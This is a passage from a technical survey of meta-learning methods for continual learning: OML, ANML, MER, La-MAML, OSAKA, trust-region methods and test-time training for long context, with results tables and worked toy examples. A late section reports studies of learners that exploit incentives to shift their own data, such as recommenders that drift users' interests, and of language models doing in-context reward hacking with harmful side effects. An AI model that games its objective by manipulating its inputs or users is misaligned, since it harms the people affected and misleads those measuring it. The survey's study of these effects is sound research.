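Fast adaptation alone might still produce a representation that resists forgetting. Javed, White and Yao (2019) tested this in *Is Fast Adaptation All You Need?* by training the same kind of encoder with the MAML objective and with the OML objective (which they call by an earlier name, MRCL). The encoder had six convolutional layers, followed by a two-layer predictor. The MAML encoder learned from separate problems, each with five Omniglot characters and five drawings of each character, while the OML encoder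 learned from streams of 200 characters.

For the test, they froze the encoders and made 50 streams of characters that neither encoder had been trained on. Each stream contained five drawings of each of 200 characters, and the predictor trained on each of the 1,000 images once, one character after another. The predictor retained the characters it had learned much better with the OML encoder than with the MAML encoder. It also classified new drawings of those characters better, so it was not merely memorising the training images.

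The MAML encoder had never had to separate more than five characters at once, so its features might simply have been worse. Javed and colleagues checked this by shuffling the images and training for three passes, and the OML and MAML encoders then did equally well. The MAML features were good enough to tell the characters apart, and the difference appeared only when the characters came in sequence. But the test streams had the same form as OML's training streams, so the experiment does not show how OML would do on a different kind of sequence.

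The MAML version in this comparison is also more stable than ordinary MAML because it freezes the encoder at test time. Javed and White report that ordinary MAML, which adapts all the weights, performed poorly in online learning even when they trained it on sequential streams. Javed and colleagues suggest that gradient descent changes the early layers to suit the current examples, which disrupts the later layers that depend on them. The quadratic tasks show a simpler version of the problem, in which a few updates erase the influence of the starting point.

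### Why another experiment found no benefit

Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018), in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, reached a different conclusion with simulated robots. They trained an initialisation with MAML and then let the robot's model of its own movements adapt continually. Changing the outer loop to match how the model would be used did not substantially improve the results.

Their system, MOLe, also protects against forgetting by keeping a separate copy of the model for each kind of situation it has inferred. At every time step it estimates how well each copy fits the latest data and updates each one in proportion to that estimate. When a fresh copy of the initialisation fits the data better than any existing copy, the system adds it. An update for a crippled leg therefore leaves the copy for normal walking almost unchanged.

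Javed and colleagues think Nagabandi and colleagues saw no benefit because interference matters less when a system can switch between models. A baseline in the robot experiments supports this explanation. It used the same MAML initialisation as MOLe but had only one model, which kept all its updates. On a six-legged robot that alternated between normal and crippled legs every 500 steps, this model did worse the second and third time the legs were normal, while MOLe improved. The change Nagabandi and colleagues made to the outer loop was also quite limited. They copied MOLe's weighted updates into training but apparently did not add a loss on earlier situations, and they say that training for longer-term adaptation might have made more difference.

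The single model did not always fail. When a simulated cheetah ran over changing slopes, the model kept adapting without apparent loss, and MOLe also used only one copy. Nagabandi and colleagues had expected uphill running to harm downhill running, but they concluded that MAML had found weights from which skill on one slope transferred easily to another.

Resetting the system to its initialisation before each adaptation would also prevent old updates from interfering. But when the researchers altered all of the cheetah's motors at once, a few steps from the initialisation were not enough to adapt, and a system that reset every time could not build on its earlier progress.

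### What OML achieves

Javed and White first tested OML on sine waves. Each stream contained ten waves, with a label identifying each, and the network trained on 40 small batches from one wave before moving to the next. A network with ordinary pre-training fitted the last wave well but had large errors on the early ones. With OML, the average error hardly rose as new waves arrived, and the network fitted the earliest waves only slightly worse than the rest.

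"Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning" also combined OML with existing continual learning methods. The table shows accuracy on new drawings after the network had learned 50 Omniglot characters. In the "fully trainable" column, all the weights could change after ordinary pre-training, while the other two columns used a frozen encoder.

| How the network learned the characters | Fully trainable network | Encoder from ordinary pre-training | OML encoder |
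|---|---|---|---|
| In order, no protection | 4.6% | 21.2% | 64.7% |
| In order, protecting weights that matter for old tasks (EWC) | 5.1% | 18.7% | 64.4% |
| In order, with replay of 200 stored examples | 52.6% | 36.7% | 68.2% |
| In order, with Meta-Experience Replay (MER) | 54.9% | 62.8% | 76.0% |
| Shuffled | 54.0% | 54.3% | 75.1% |

Freezing an ordinary encoder had mixed effects. For instance, it raised accuracy when the network had no protection against forgetting but lowered it with ordinary replay. The OML encoder gave the highest accuracy in every row. With no protection, it matched the best result without OML (64.7% against 62.8%, a gap smaller than the spread between runs). Some forgetting remained, since shuffling the same data raised accuracy by another ten points. The OML encoder also improved learning on shuffled data, so not all of its advantage comes from better retention.

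The OML features turned out to be sparse, although nothing in the objective asked for this. On average, an image activated 3.8% of them, compared with 38% after ordinary pre-training. To see why this helps, suppose the predictor is a single linear layer that outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$. A gradient step on an example with error $e$, using half the squared error as the loss, changes the prediction for another input $x'$ by exactly

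$$-\alpha\, e\, \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x').$$

If two inputs have no active features in common, learning one cannot affect the other. The OML representation has 2,304 features. Two random sets that each contain 3.8% of them would share about 3 features, while two sets that each contain 38% would share more than 300. This calculation is only a guide to the real network, whose predictor has two layers.

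Sparsity alone is not enough to prevent forgetting. Javed and White also tried a method that enforces sparsity directly. When they tuned it to activate 4.9% of the features per image, 14% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active for any image. OML had no dead features and spread different inputs over the whole representation, which leaves more room to keep them apart.

### Gating the network with ANML

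*Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of objective with a different design, called ANML. A second network takes the input and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each feature in the main network. Multiplying each feature by its number suppresses many of the features. A suppressed feature contributes less to the output and receives a smaller update, so this gating reduces interference during both prediction and learning.

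In each round of training, the main network took 20 steps on drawings of a single character. The outer loop then measured the loss on those drawings and on 64 others, chosen at random from all the training characters to stand in for the network's earlier knowledge. This approximation takes little compute because each simulated stream contains only one new character, yet the resulting network handled much longer streams.

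Beaulieu and colleagues then trained the network on 600 unfamiliar characters in sequence, with 15 drawings of each and 9,000 updates in total. At the end, ANML classified 63.8% of new drawings correctly. OML classified 18.2% correctly, or 44.2% when only its last layer could learn. ANML reached 71% when the same images came in shuffled order, so it lost about a tenth of its accuracy when trained in sequence. OML lost 70% of its accuracy in the same comparison, and a network with ordinary pre-training lost 99%.

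The gate cut the share of active features from 53% to 5.9%. OML's features were even sparser, at 3.9%, but it forgot more, which is further evidence that sparsity is not the whole explanation. The gate also made the characters easier to tell apart. Labelling each image by its nearest neighbours was right 57% of the time with the features before gating and 81.1% with the features after gating.

Much of the protection against forgetting depended on frozen layers. At test time, only the last layer of ANML's main network could change. When Beaulieu and colleagues let the whole main network learn, accuracy after 600 characters fell to 31.5%. Letting OML's encoder learn reduced its accuracy to below 1%. Both methods stay stable by fixing most of the network's features in advance, which works well if new tasks need the same features as the training tasks. The test characters came from the same dataset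 as the training characters, and Beaulieu and colleagues leave open whether ANML would work on entirely new types of task. They also tuned the step size separately for each length of stream, which requires knowing the stream's length in advance.

### Can gradient agreement protect earlier tasks?

Meta-learning arguably gives some protection against forgetting even without a loss term for earlier tasks. The expansion by Nichol and colleagues showed that MAML and Reptile favour weights at which gradients from different batches agree, so an update should do less damage to earlier learning.

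For ordinary MAML, the argument holds only within a task, because both batches come from the same task. The protection may extend to other tasks if their data is similar enough to resemble another batch from that task, which would fit the result for the running cheetah.

Riemer and colleagues extend the agreement across tasks by changing what goes into the inner loop. Their method, Meta-Experience Replay (MER), keeps a small memory in which every past example has an equal chance of a place. For each new example, it draws several old ones from the memory, takes a gradient step on each example in turn, and then moves the weights only part of the way towards the result, as in Reptile. The batches now come from different tasks, so the method approximately minimises

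$$L(x_i) + L(x_j) - \alpha\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

for pairs of examples from anywhere in the past, where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients on examples $x_i$ and $x_j$. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting* reports that MER's lead over other methods grows as the memory gets smaller and as the data change more often.

But MER does include a retention term, because replaying old examples puts their loss into the objective. In the Omniglot results above, MER scored 54.9% with a fully trainable network and ordinary replay scored 52.6%, a difference within the spread between runs. The gap was much larger with a pre-trained encoder (62.8% against 36.7%). But Javed and White note that MER makes several updates for every new example, so the extra training may account for part of this lead.

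Liu and colleagues separated the two effects more carefully. They trained agents to balance a pole and to swing up a jointed arm, and allowed every method one network update per time step. A version based on Reptile greatly reduced interference and made the agents' performance more stable. Directly maximising the gradients' inner product reduced interference much less, as did using batches 10 to 40 times larger. Reptile's benefit therefore seems to involve more than the first-order agreement that the argument relies on, perhaps because it simulates several real steps and so includes the curvature that the inner product misses. However, each agent learned only one control problem, so these results concern forgetting within a task.

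Later methods build on the same ideas. For instance, La-MAML adjusts a separate learning rate for each weight, according to *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022). *A Simple Recipe to Meta Learn Forward and Backward Transfer* (2023) criticises many popular algorithms in this family because their optimisation is unstable and takes a lot of computation.

### Does quick relearning make up for forgetting?

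All the accuracies above come from testing a network on old tasks without first adapting it to them. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* that this overstates forgetting. They trained image classifiers on sequences of 5 to 20 tasks and saved the network after each task. They then adapted every saved network to every task, past and future, with ten gradient steps on 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples.

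Without examples, a network trained simply on one task after another often did little better than chance on old tasks. Given five examples, it recovered most of its earlier accuracy and came close to methods that replayed old examples throughout training. The gain was significantly larger on old tasks than on tasks the network had not yet trained on, so some information about the old tasks must have survived in the weights.

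However, the networks did not get better at relearning as the sequence went on. Inamdar and colleagues tried to change this with foresight meta-learning. Before the network trains fully on the next task, it takes a MAML step using five examples per class from each of the next few tasks (usually three). This step is meant to improve adaptation to these tasks, whereas OML and ANML are meant to preserve what the network has already learned.

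For most methods, foresight improved accuracy on later tasks after five examples, including tasks further ahead than those used for foresight. It sometimes also improved relearning of old tasks, although the objective did not include them. It did not improve accuracy on later tasks when the tasks had little in common. A system that learns from a live stream cannot access future examples, so it would have to delay its training by several tasks to use the method.

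They also measured adaptation speed separately from accuracy. Their score rescales each network's errors so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0, and measures how quickly the error falls as examples are added. Foresight improved this speed slightly on average, and on the sequences of photographs the improvement grew over time. But a network can score well on speed and still be inaccurate. A network whose error drops from 80% to 40% after one example and then stays there counts as faster than one whose error falls steadily from 30% to 10% over two examples, although the second network is more accurate throughout.

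Inamdar and colleagues suggest that engineers may be able to rely on a few examples at test time instead of replaying old data during training. This is reasonable if the system knows which task is coming, has examples of it, and can train on them before its answers count. A photo classifier that returns to an old set of categories might meet all three conditions. An assistant that no longer keeps customers' addresses private does not, because it may reveal an address before anyone notices that it needs retraining. The relevant measure for that assistant is therefore its accuracy before any retraining.

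The relearning test also does not measure how adapting a saved network to one task affects its performance on the others. In the quadratic example, the relearning step on task 1 reduces the loss on that task from 0.411 to 0.103 but raises the loss on task 2 from 0.008 to 0.269. If a system keeps such updates, every return to an old task can make it forget a newer one.

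## What changes when a learner is trained on a whole stream of tasks?

An outer loop that trains on streams of tasks can score the learner after several updates instead of one, so that forgetting and poor preparation for later tasks raise the training loss. OML uses this kind of scoring to train for retention. Other designs score different parts of the stream, and one of them still returns to the initialisation before every update. Several of these methods clearly beat plain fine-tuning, although the ones that retain most also store or regenerate old data. Training on streams also brings a new risk, because if the learner's outputs affect its later data, the outer loop may favour learners that make that data easier.

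### The sequence objective

With carried-over updates, the weights after task $k$ are $\theta_k = U(\theta_{k-1}, D_k)$. A general objective for a stream of $T$ tasks is

$$J(\theta_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big(\underbrace{L_k(\theta_k)}_{\text{quick learning}} + \lambda\underbrace{\sum_{j<k} L_j(\theta_k)}_{\text{retention}} + \mu\underbrace{L_{k+1}(\theta_k)}_{\text{preparation}}\Big)\right],$$

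where $L_j$ is the loss on query examples from task $j$ and the average runs over streams. The first term measures each task right after the learner adapts to it, and the second measures all the earlier tasks again at that point. The third measures the next task before the learner has any data from it, and drops out at the end of the stream. MAML uses only the first term, and starts every task from $\theta_0$.

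When updates carry over from one task to the next, training rewards some preparation for later tasks even without the third term. Task $k+1$ starts from $\theta_k$, the weights after task $k$, so its loss after adaptation depends on them.

The choice of terms in the outer objective matters a great deal. If task 2 always follows task 1 in the earlier example of two quadratic tasks, with a step size of 0.5, the two updates give $\theta_1 = 0.5\,\theta_0$ and $\theta_2 = 0.9 + 0.05\,\theta_0$. If the outer loop minimises only the total loss at the end of the stream, the best initialisation is −5.14, because the second update then lands on the joint solution of 0.643. But the first update leaves the weight at −2.57, where the loss on task 1 is 3.31, so the learner performs badly until the stream ends.

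If the objective also includes the loss on task 1 right after the first update, the best initialisation moves to −0.14. The second update then ends at 0.893 and raises the loss on task 1 to 0.40. The initialisation has little effect on this, because the second step erases most of its influence. Changing the size of that step works better. Starting from 0, a second step of size 0.357 ends at 0.643, with no loss on task 1 after the first update and the lowest possible total loss at the end.

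### Training on transitions between tasks

Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, focused on preparation. They studied agents whose environment keeps changing, for instance because an opponent is also learning, and treated the changes as a chain in which each task depends on the one before. In simplified notation, their objective is

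$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{i} L_{i+1}\big(U(\theta, D_i)\big).$$

The agent adapts on experience from task $i$, and the outer loop scores the result on task $i+1$. The update $U$ is typically two to five gradient steps, and the outer loop also learns their sizes. The method assumes that experience of one task contains information about the next.

If the two quadratic tasks strictly alternate, an agent trained on the stream can learn to use data from one task to prepare for the other. The best initialisation is then 1.76, and a step on task 1 from there ends at 0.88, close to the solution of task 2. The total loss on the upcoming tasks is 0.59, compared with 1.25 from MAML's initialisation.

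Every update starts from the same $\theta$, even though the tasks form a sequence. Al-Shedivat and colleagues tried optimising over updates that carried over from one task to the next, but training was unstable and often diverged. Their agent therefore adapts to the latest change without building on earlier adaptations.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested their meta-learning method on a simulated walking robot with hand-designed changes and on RoboSumo. In RoboSumo, two simulated robots compete over many rounds, and both may update their behaviour between rounds. They report that the meta-learned strategies clearly beat other ways of adapting when experience between changes was scarce. The meta-learners also did best when a varied population of agents competed for a few generations, with losers removed and winners duplicated. Neither test requires much retention, since an agent can win the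 current round even if it has forgotten how it beat an earlier opponent.

### Deciding when to reset

A learner facing a stream of tasks may not know when the task has changed. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)*, by Caccia, Rodríguez and colleagues (2020), proposed a test that includes this difficulty. The learner pre-trains on one family of tasks, then enters a stream in which task changes are unmarked, old tasks return and some tasks come from outside the pre-training distribution. Every prediction counts towards the score, and the learner makes each one before it receives the label.

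Retention counts toward this cumulative score only in proportion to how often a task comes back. If a task makes up 1% of the stream and accuracy on it falls from 90% to 50%, the score drops by 0.4 percentage points. Caccia and colleagues accept this because forgetting a rare task can free capacity for common ones. But they warn that a medical system of this kind could forget how to diagnose patients from an earlier population.

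Their method, Continual-MAML, begins with ordinary MAML training, so its outer loop doesn't score whole sequences in advance. It keeps slow weights $\phi$, which serve as the initialisation, and fast weights $\theta$, which make the predictions. At each step of the stream it does the following:

1. It predicts with the fast weights, receives the labels and computes the loss.
2. It adapts a fresh copy of $\phi$ to the same batch and computes the loss of that copy.
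3. If the fast weights are not much worse than the fresh copy, it assumes that the task is unchanged and keeps adapting them.
4. If they are worse by more than a set threshold, it assumes that the task has changed. It updates $\phi$ with the data from the old task, by a larger amount if that task was unfamiliar, and then restarts the fast weights from $\phi$.

The learner therefore resets its fast weights while carrying over some of what it learned in the slow ones.

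In one experiment, the learner had to tell apart four characters, first from a familiar alphabet and later also from a new one. In some tasks, it had to sort the same kind of images by font instead. Each task lasted 50 steps on average in one version of the experiment and 10 in the other. The table shows cumulative accuracy in per cent; guessing would score 25.

| Method | All tasks, long runs | Fonts, long runs | All tasks, short runs | Fonts, short runs |
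|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that keeps every update | 64.0 | 52.9 | 26.6 | 26.1 |
| MAML, restarting from a fixed initialisation | 71.2 | 37.9 | 69.3 | 40.4 |
| ANIL, adapting only the head | 69.4 | 33.2 | 70.2 | 35.1 |
| Continual-MAML without change detection | 74.8 | 59.5 | 72.8 | 54.4 |
| Continual-MAML | 86.3 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 58.5 |

When tasks changed quickly, fine-tuning was barely better than guessing. MAML and ANIL did well on familiar characters but poorly on fonts, which need different features. Continual-MAML had the best overall result in both versions, though with short runs it was slightly behind ANIL on the familiar alphabet (84.9% against 88.4%). Updating the initialisation apparently lowers accuracy on the tasks it already suited.

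Change detection helps only when runs are long enough. On a harder set of photographs, Continual-MAML scored 69.1% with long runs, compared with 59.3% for MAML. With short runs, Continual-MAML scored 53.4%, with large differences between repetitions, while MAML scored 60.4%. Removing the detection raised Continual-MAML's score to 59.7%.

### Learning how far each weight may move

*La-MAML* (Gupta, Yadav and Paull, 2020) adds the retention term to the outer loop while the stream is running. Its base method is also called Continual-MAML, but is a different algorithm. Unlike OML, La-MAML keeps updating the whole network, and it protects old tasks with a small replay memory and a separate step size for every weight.

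For each small batch from the current task, La-MAML takes one trial gradient step per example. It then measures the loss of the resulting weights on the batch together with old examples from the memory. For weight $i$, the gradient of this loss with respect to the step size is approximately

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_i} \approx -\,g_i^{\text{meta}}\, g_i^{\text{inner}},$$

where $g_i^{\text{inner}}$ is the sum of the gradients from the trial steps and $g_i^{\text{meta}}$ is the gradient of the loss on new and old examples afterwards. If the two have the same sign, moving the weight helps the tasks as a whole, and its step size grows. If they have opposite signs, the step size shrinks. La-MAML makes this adjustment first and only then changes the weights permanently, leaving alone any weight whose step size has fallen to zero or below. The protection is temporary, since a step size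 can grow again when a later task agrees with the old ones.

Gupta and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks and trained each method on a single pass through the data. The memory held at most 200 images, or two per class, and at test time they gave the network each image's task identity.

| Method | Final accuracy | Backward transfer, in points |
|---|---|---|
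| Ordinary replay | 47.9% | −12.5 |
| Meta-Experience Replay | 51.4% | −12.8 |
| Meta-learning with fixed step sizes | 55.6% | −9.5 |
| Ordinary replay with learned step sizes | 56.1% | −7.6 |
| La-MAML | 61.2% | −9.0 |

Learned step sizes and meta-learning each improved on ordinary replay by about eight points, and combining them did better than either alone. It is harder to tell whether agreement between gradients explains these gains. The cosine similarity between gradients on old and new examples, where 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.002 with ordinary replay to 0.019 with La-MAML. That is a large relative increase, but the gradients remained almost unrelated.

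On simpler tasks with rotated digits, La-MAML matched the 77.4% accuracy of Meta-Experience Replay in about a fifth of the running time. But it forgot somewhat more, losing 8.6 points on earlier tasks compared with 5.6 for Meta-Experience Replay.

### Two approaches from 2026

Retention methods might also produce fast adaptation without an explicit outer loop. Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026), in *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner*, combined replay with EWC, the method that protects weights important to old tasks. While learning task $t$, they minimise

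$$L_t(\theta) + \beta\sum_{i<t} L_i(\theta; \tilde D_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i<t}(\theta-\theta_i^*)^\top F_i\,(\theta-\theta_i^*).$$

Here $\tilde D_i$ is data that a generative model produces to imitate task $i$, and $\theta_i^*$ denotes the weights at the end of that task. The Fisher information matrix $F_i$ measures how sensitive the model's output distribution is to changes in the weights. The last term keeps the weights in a "trust region" around the old solutions.

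Close to $\theta_i^*$, the gradient of the replay term is approximately $F_i(\theta-\theta_i^*)$, so replay and the penalty together contribute $(\beta+\lambda)F_i(\theta-\theta_i^*)$ to the gradient. Under the same approximations, MAML's outer gradient for the old task is $(1-\alpha\rho_i)F_i(\theta-\theta_i^*)$, where $\rho_i$ is the curvature along the single dominant direction of $F_i$. The two gradients point in the same direction as long as $\alpha\rho_i < 1$.

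This is weaker evidence for implicit meta-learning than it sounds, because setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves the direction unchanged, so by the same argument plain replay is also an implicit meta-learner. The derivation gives no reason to expect the combined method to adapt faster than replay alone, so evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

Those experiments used diffusion models, which generate outputs by removing noise step by step. On ten robot manipulation tasks, the trust-region method finished with an average success rate of 88.3% and had lost 4.4 points on earlier tasks. Replay alone reached 85.3% and lost 8.2 points, while EWC alone reached 17.6%. Two methods that adapt meta-learning to streams scored about 78%, although they used a first-order approximation and a single inner step. On image generation, the trust-region method also had the best quality and the least forgetting.

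Wang and colleagues then counted how many updates it took to recover performance on the first task after each new task arrived. On the robot tasks, the trust-region method took 2 to 45 updates to regain 90% of its original success rate. Replay was about as fast until the last task, when it needed 8,000. On the image tasks, the trust-region method always came back to within 30% of its original quality score in at most 55 updates, but after the third task it never came back to within 10%. Replay of the first task continued during these recoveries, so the counts don't measure relearning from a few fresh examples.

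The method stores no old examples, but it has to generate them, and the penalty as written needs at least one more network-sized vector for every past task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well if the tasks have no good shared solution near the first task's weights.

The other approach, used in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), divides the work between two networks. A fast learner trains on the current task, then a "meta learner" learns to reproduce its behaviour while trying to preserve that of earlier tasks. When a new task arrives, the system briefly tries three starting points: the meta learner, the previous fast learner and random weights. It continues from the one that earns the most reward. In small video games, the system chose the meta learner 95.1% of the time when it had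 encountered the game before.

The meta learner learns by imitating past policies on stored experience. Its name is slightly misleading, because no outer loop trains it to make later adaptation fast. Imitation worked well for retention. After ten robot tasks, the better version had an average success rate of 76.7%, compared with 49.1% for PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task, and 3.7% for fine-tuning. But it learned new robot tasks no faster than a network that started from random weights each time, scoring −0.003 on a measure of faster learning where zero means no advantage.

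Sun and colleagues need a second network and a store of about 1% to 2% of each task's data to achieve this retention. Their system also needs a signal when one task ends and the next begins, which OSAKA omits by design.

### Short horizons, unfamiliar streams and stored data

All these methods simulate or measure far fewer consecutive updates than a deployed system might make. Al-Shedivat and colleagues look one task ahead, and each La-MAML trial lasts for one small batch. Damage that builds up slowly can go undetected over so few updates. Suppose an old task has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and each update moves the weight by 0.01 in the same direction, starting from 0. After five updates the loss is 0.00125, and after 500 it is 12.5. La-MAML has some protection because it measures the loss on replayed examples for as long as it runs, but an outer loop that stops before deployment doesn't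 have this protection.

Lengthening the simulated stream is difficult because the outer gradient is multiplied by one factor for every update. In the two-task example, only 0.0125% of the signal from the initialisation is left after three pairs of updates. If steps overshoot badly, the factors exceed 1 in size and the gradient explodes instead. This may be part of why Al-Shedivat and colleagues saw training diverge.

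Training on sequences also makes the learner depend on the pattern of those sequences. The initialisation at 1.76 works because task 2 always follows task 1. If task 1 repeats instead, the loss after adaptation is 0.39, compared with 0.0006 from MAML's initialisation. A learner specialised in one kind of change can therefore do much worse than ordinary MAML when the task stays the same.

An operator may not be allowed to store users' data. The stored examples also determine what the outer loop can protect. La-MAML gives every past example an equal chance of being stored, so if the memory holds 200 of 100,000 past examples, something that occurred once has a 0.2% chance of being in it.

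One way around this is to rehearse on other data in advance. *MePo* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cuts pre-training data into artificial task sequences, trains a model on each sequence in order, and corrects it with held-out examples from all the tasks together. It then moves the initialisation part of the way towards the result, as in Reptile. Adding this stage to existing methods improved their results by up to 15.1% on CIFAR-100, without any replay during the later stream. The developer still needs the original pre-training data once, and the artificial sequences must resemble the real ones closely enough.

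### When the learner influences its own data

The sequence objective so far treats the stream as unaffected by the learner's predictions. In OSAKA, for example, tasks change with fixed probabilities. But a news recommender's recommendations can change what users like or drive some of them away. If the remaining users are easier to predict, the recommender's accuracy rises even though its predictions for any given user have not improved.

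*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes in a system's input data that the system itself causes. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning leads drivers to avoid a crash. In the paper, a system has an incentive to cause a shift if doing so would improve its measured performance. The incentive is hidden if the learning algorithm would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited training. For example, a recommender that minimises only its current error gains nothing from making tomorrow's users easier to predict. If an outer loop measures tomorrow's error, the recommender can learn to act on this incentive, even though the loss function has not changed.

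Their outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the step size.

In the first experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of 0, so the intended answer is always 0. But if its prediction for the first number is above 0.5, the second number has no noise at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Always predicting 0 gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Keeping the first prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes 1 from the error on the other, for a total of about 1.25.

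Gradient descent on the current loss pulls the prediction towards 0, because the noise at each step depends only on the previous prediction. Population-based training compares the learners' losses at the end of an interval. Learners that predicted above 0.5 just before the comparison tend to have lower losses, so the outer loop copies them. Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary training passed this test, but adding the outer loop could lead to high rates of failure.

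In the second experiment, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. An agent that optimises only the current reward should always defect, but cooperating now increases the reward in the next round. Some agents learned to cooperate even though they were meant to optimise only the current reward. This happened with meta-learning and sometimes with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, so methods without an outer loop can also reveal the incentive.

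The third experiment simulated content recommendation. Recommenders trained with the outer loop caused earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests. They also changed the user base more than other recommenders that performed equally well.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Several learners run in parallel copies of the environment and move to a different copy at every step. If there are more copies than steps between outer updates, the outer loop scores each learner before it returns to a copy it has influenced, so the learner can't benefit from its own influence. This worked in the two small tests but not in the recommendation simulation. It also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, which would be hard to guarantee for users who talk to one another.

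The small tests show that adding an outer loop can change which behaviour a learner acquires, even when the loss stays the same. They don't show how often this happens in practice, because Krueger and colleagues built the incentive into each environment and made the tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive it could detect. Population-based training also gives the outer loop unusual power, because it selects complete sets of weights. MAML and La-MAML send gradients through recorded examples, which they treat as fixed, so the effect would probably be weaker or absent there. RoboSumo is closer to the risky case, because the opponent learns from rounds in which the agent took part.

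Language models can also influence their own later inputs while their weights stay fixed, because their outputs change the world and so change what they read next. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) show that such loops can lead a model to optimise an objective at test time while causing harmful side effects. Their setting is a more realistic version of the feedback in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, but it has no outer loop that selects learners for exploiting the feedback.

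## Do language models that update their weights keep what they learned?

Language models can store new information in their weights, but they often lose part of it with later updates. One model that trained on the text it was reading kept enough to predict what came next, but it could not repeat a code that had left its attention window. Another model, which wrote its own training data, gradually got worse on earlier passages. Methods that edit individual facts have kept most of 20,000 edits when they account for how the model changes as edits accumulate.

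| Method | What its training optimises | What changes in use | How long the change stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training (TTT-E2E) | Prediction of the next stretch of text, after updates on the stretches before it | Some of the weights, about every 1,000 tokens | Until the text ends |
| Self-written training data (SEAL) | Performance on one passage or puzzle after one update | Weights, through small added matrices | Indefinitely, unless later updates overwrite it |
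| Learned editors (such as RLEdit) | Correct answers on new facts, and unchanged answers elsewhere | Weights in a chosen set of layers | Indefinitely, unless later edits overwrite it |

### Learning from the text while reading it

A standard transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so the compute per token grows with the length of the text. Sliding-window attention uses less compute because it covers only the latest tokens, but the model loses direct access to earlier ones. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called TTT-E2E in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. It combines a window of about 8,000 tokens with gradient steps on the text, so that information can pass into the weights before it leaves the window.

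The model reads in batches of $b$ tokens, about 1,000 in the main experiments. After batch $i$ it takes one step on its own prediction errors:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1}),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the log loss on token $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size. No one has to supply labels, because the text contains the right answer to every prediction. The outer loop then looks for the initialisation $W_0$ with the lowest average loss over a text of $T$ tokens:

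$$\min_{W_0}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \ell_t(W_{i-1}).$$

The training objective measures the loss on each batch using the weights from just before the model updates on that batch. This is the preparation term of the general sequence objective. Updates carry over from one batch to the next, but the objective never includes a retest on an earlier batch. The model is therefore trained to keep information from the start of a book only if it helps predict later pages.

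The meta-learned initialisation makes a large difference. In a toy version with no attention, the model took only the current token as input. After ordinary training, updating on the text hardly improved its predictions, but with an initialisation trained for these updates, it did almost as well as a model with full attention.

Tandon and colleagues update only the last quarter of the model's blocks, and within these only the MLP layers, which process each position separately. Updating the attention layers as well made the outer loop unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed to preserve knowledge from pre-training. Updates accumulate within a text, about 128 of them for 128,000 tokens, and the weights return to $W_0$ before the next text.

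The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. On books, TTT-E2E had a slightly lower loss than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two recurrent designs, fell behind on longer texts. The gain is small. With 760 million weights and texts of 8,000 tokens, TTT-E2E had a loss of 2.805 and full attention had 2.827, so TTT-E2E was effectively choosing among about 2% fewer tokens at each step. The bigger benefit is speed, since TTT-E2E read 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention. However, training it on short texts, which most pre-training uses, took 3.4 times as long.

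TTT-E2E's lower average loss does not prove that it remembers more than full attention, because most of its advantage came from the early part of each text, including the first 1,000 tokens, before any update had taken place. Tandon and colleagues suggest that it did better there because its weights only have to suit the next batch, whereas those of a full-attention model have to suit every position in the text. Late in the text the two methods were nearly equal. This is still evidence that TTT-E2E has some memory, because its attention window covered only a sixteenth of a 128,000-token text, and a model with the same window and no updates did much worse.

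### What compression leaves out

Tests of exact recall gave a very different result. In the simplest test, the experimenters hid a pass-key in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model to repeat it. The table compares three of the 3-billion-weight models and lists the share of the text that the window covered.

| Length of text, in tokens | Share inside the window | Full attention | Window only | Window and updates (TTT-E2E) |
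|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 99% | 7% | 6% |

With or without updates, the model's scores follow the share of the text inside the window, as we would expect if it found the key whenever the key was still in the window and almost never otherwise. The updates apparently preserved no usable information about the key. When the hidden item was a long random identifier, even full attention found it only 64% of the time at 128,000 tokens, while TTT-E2E found it 3% of the time.

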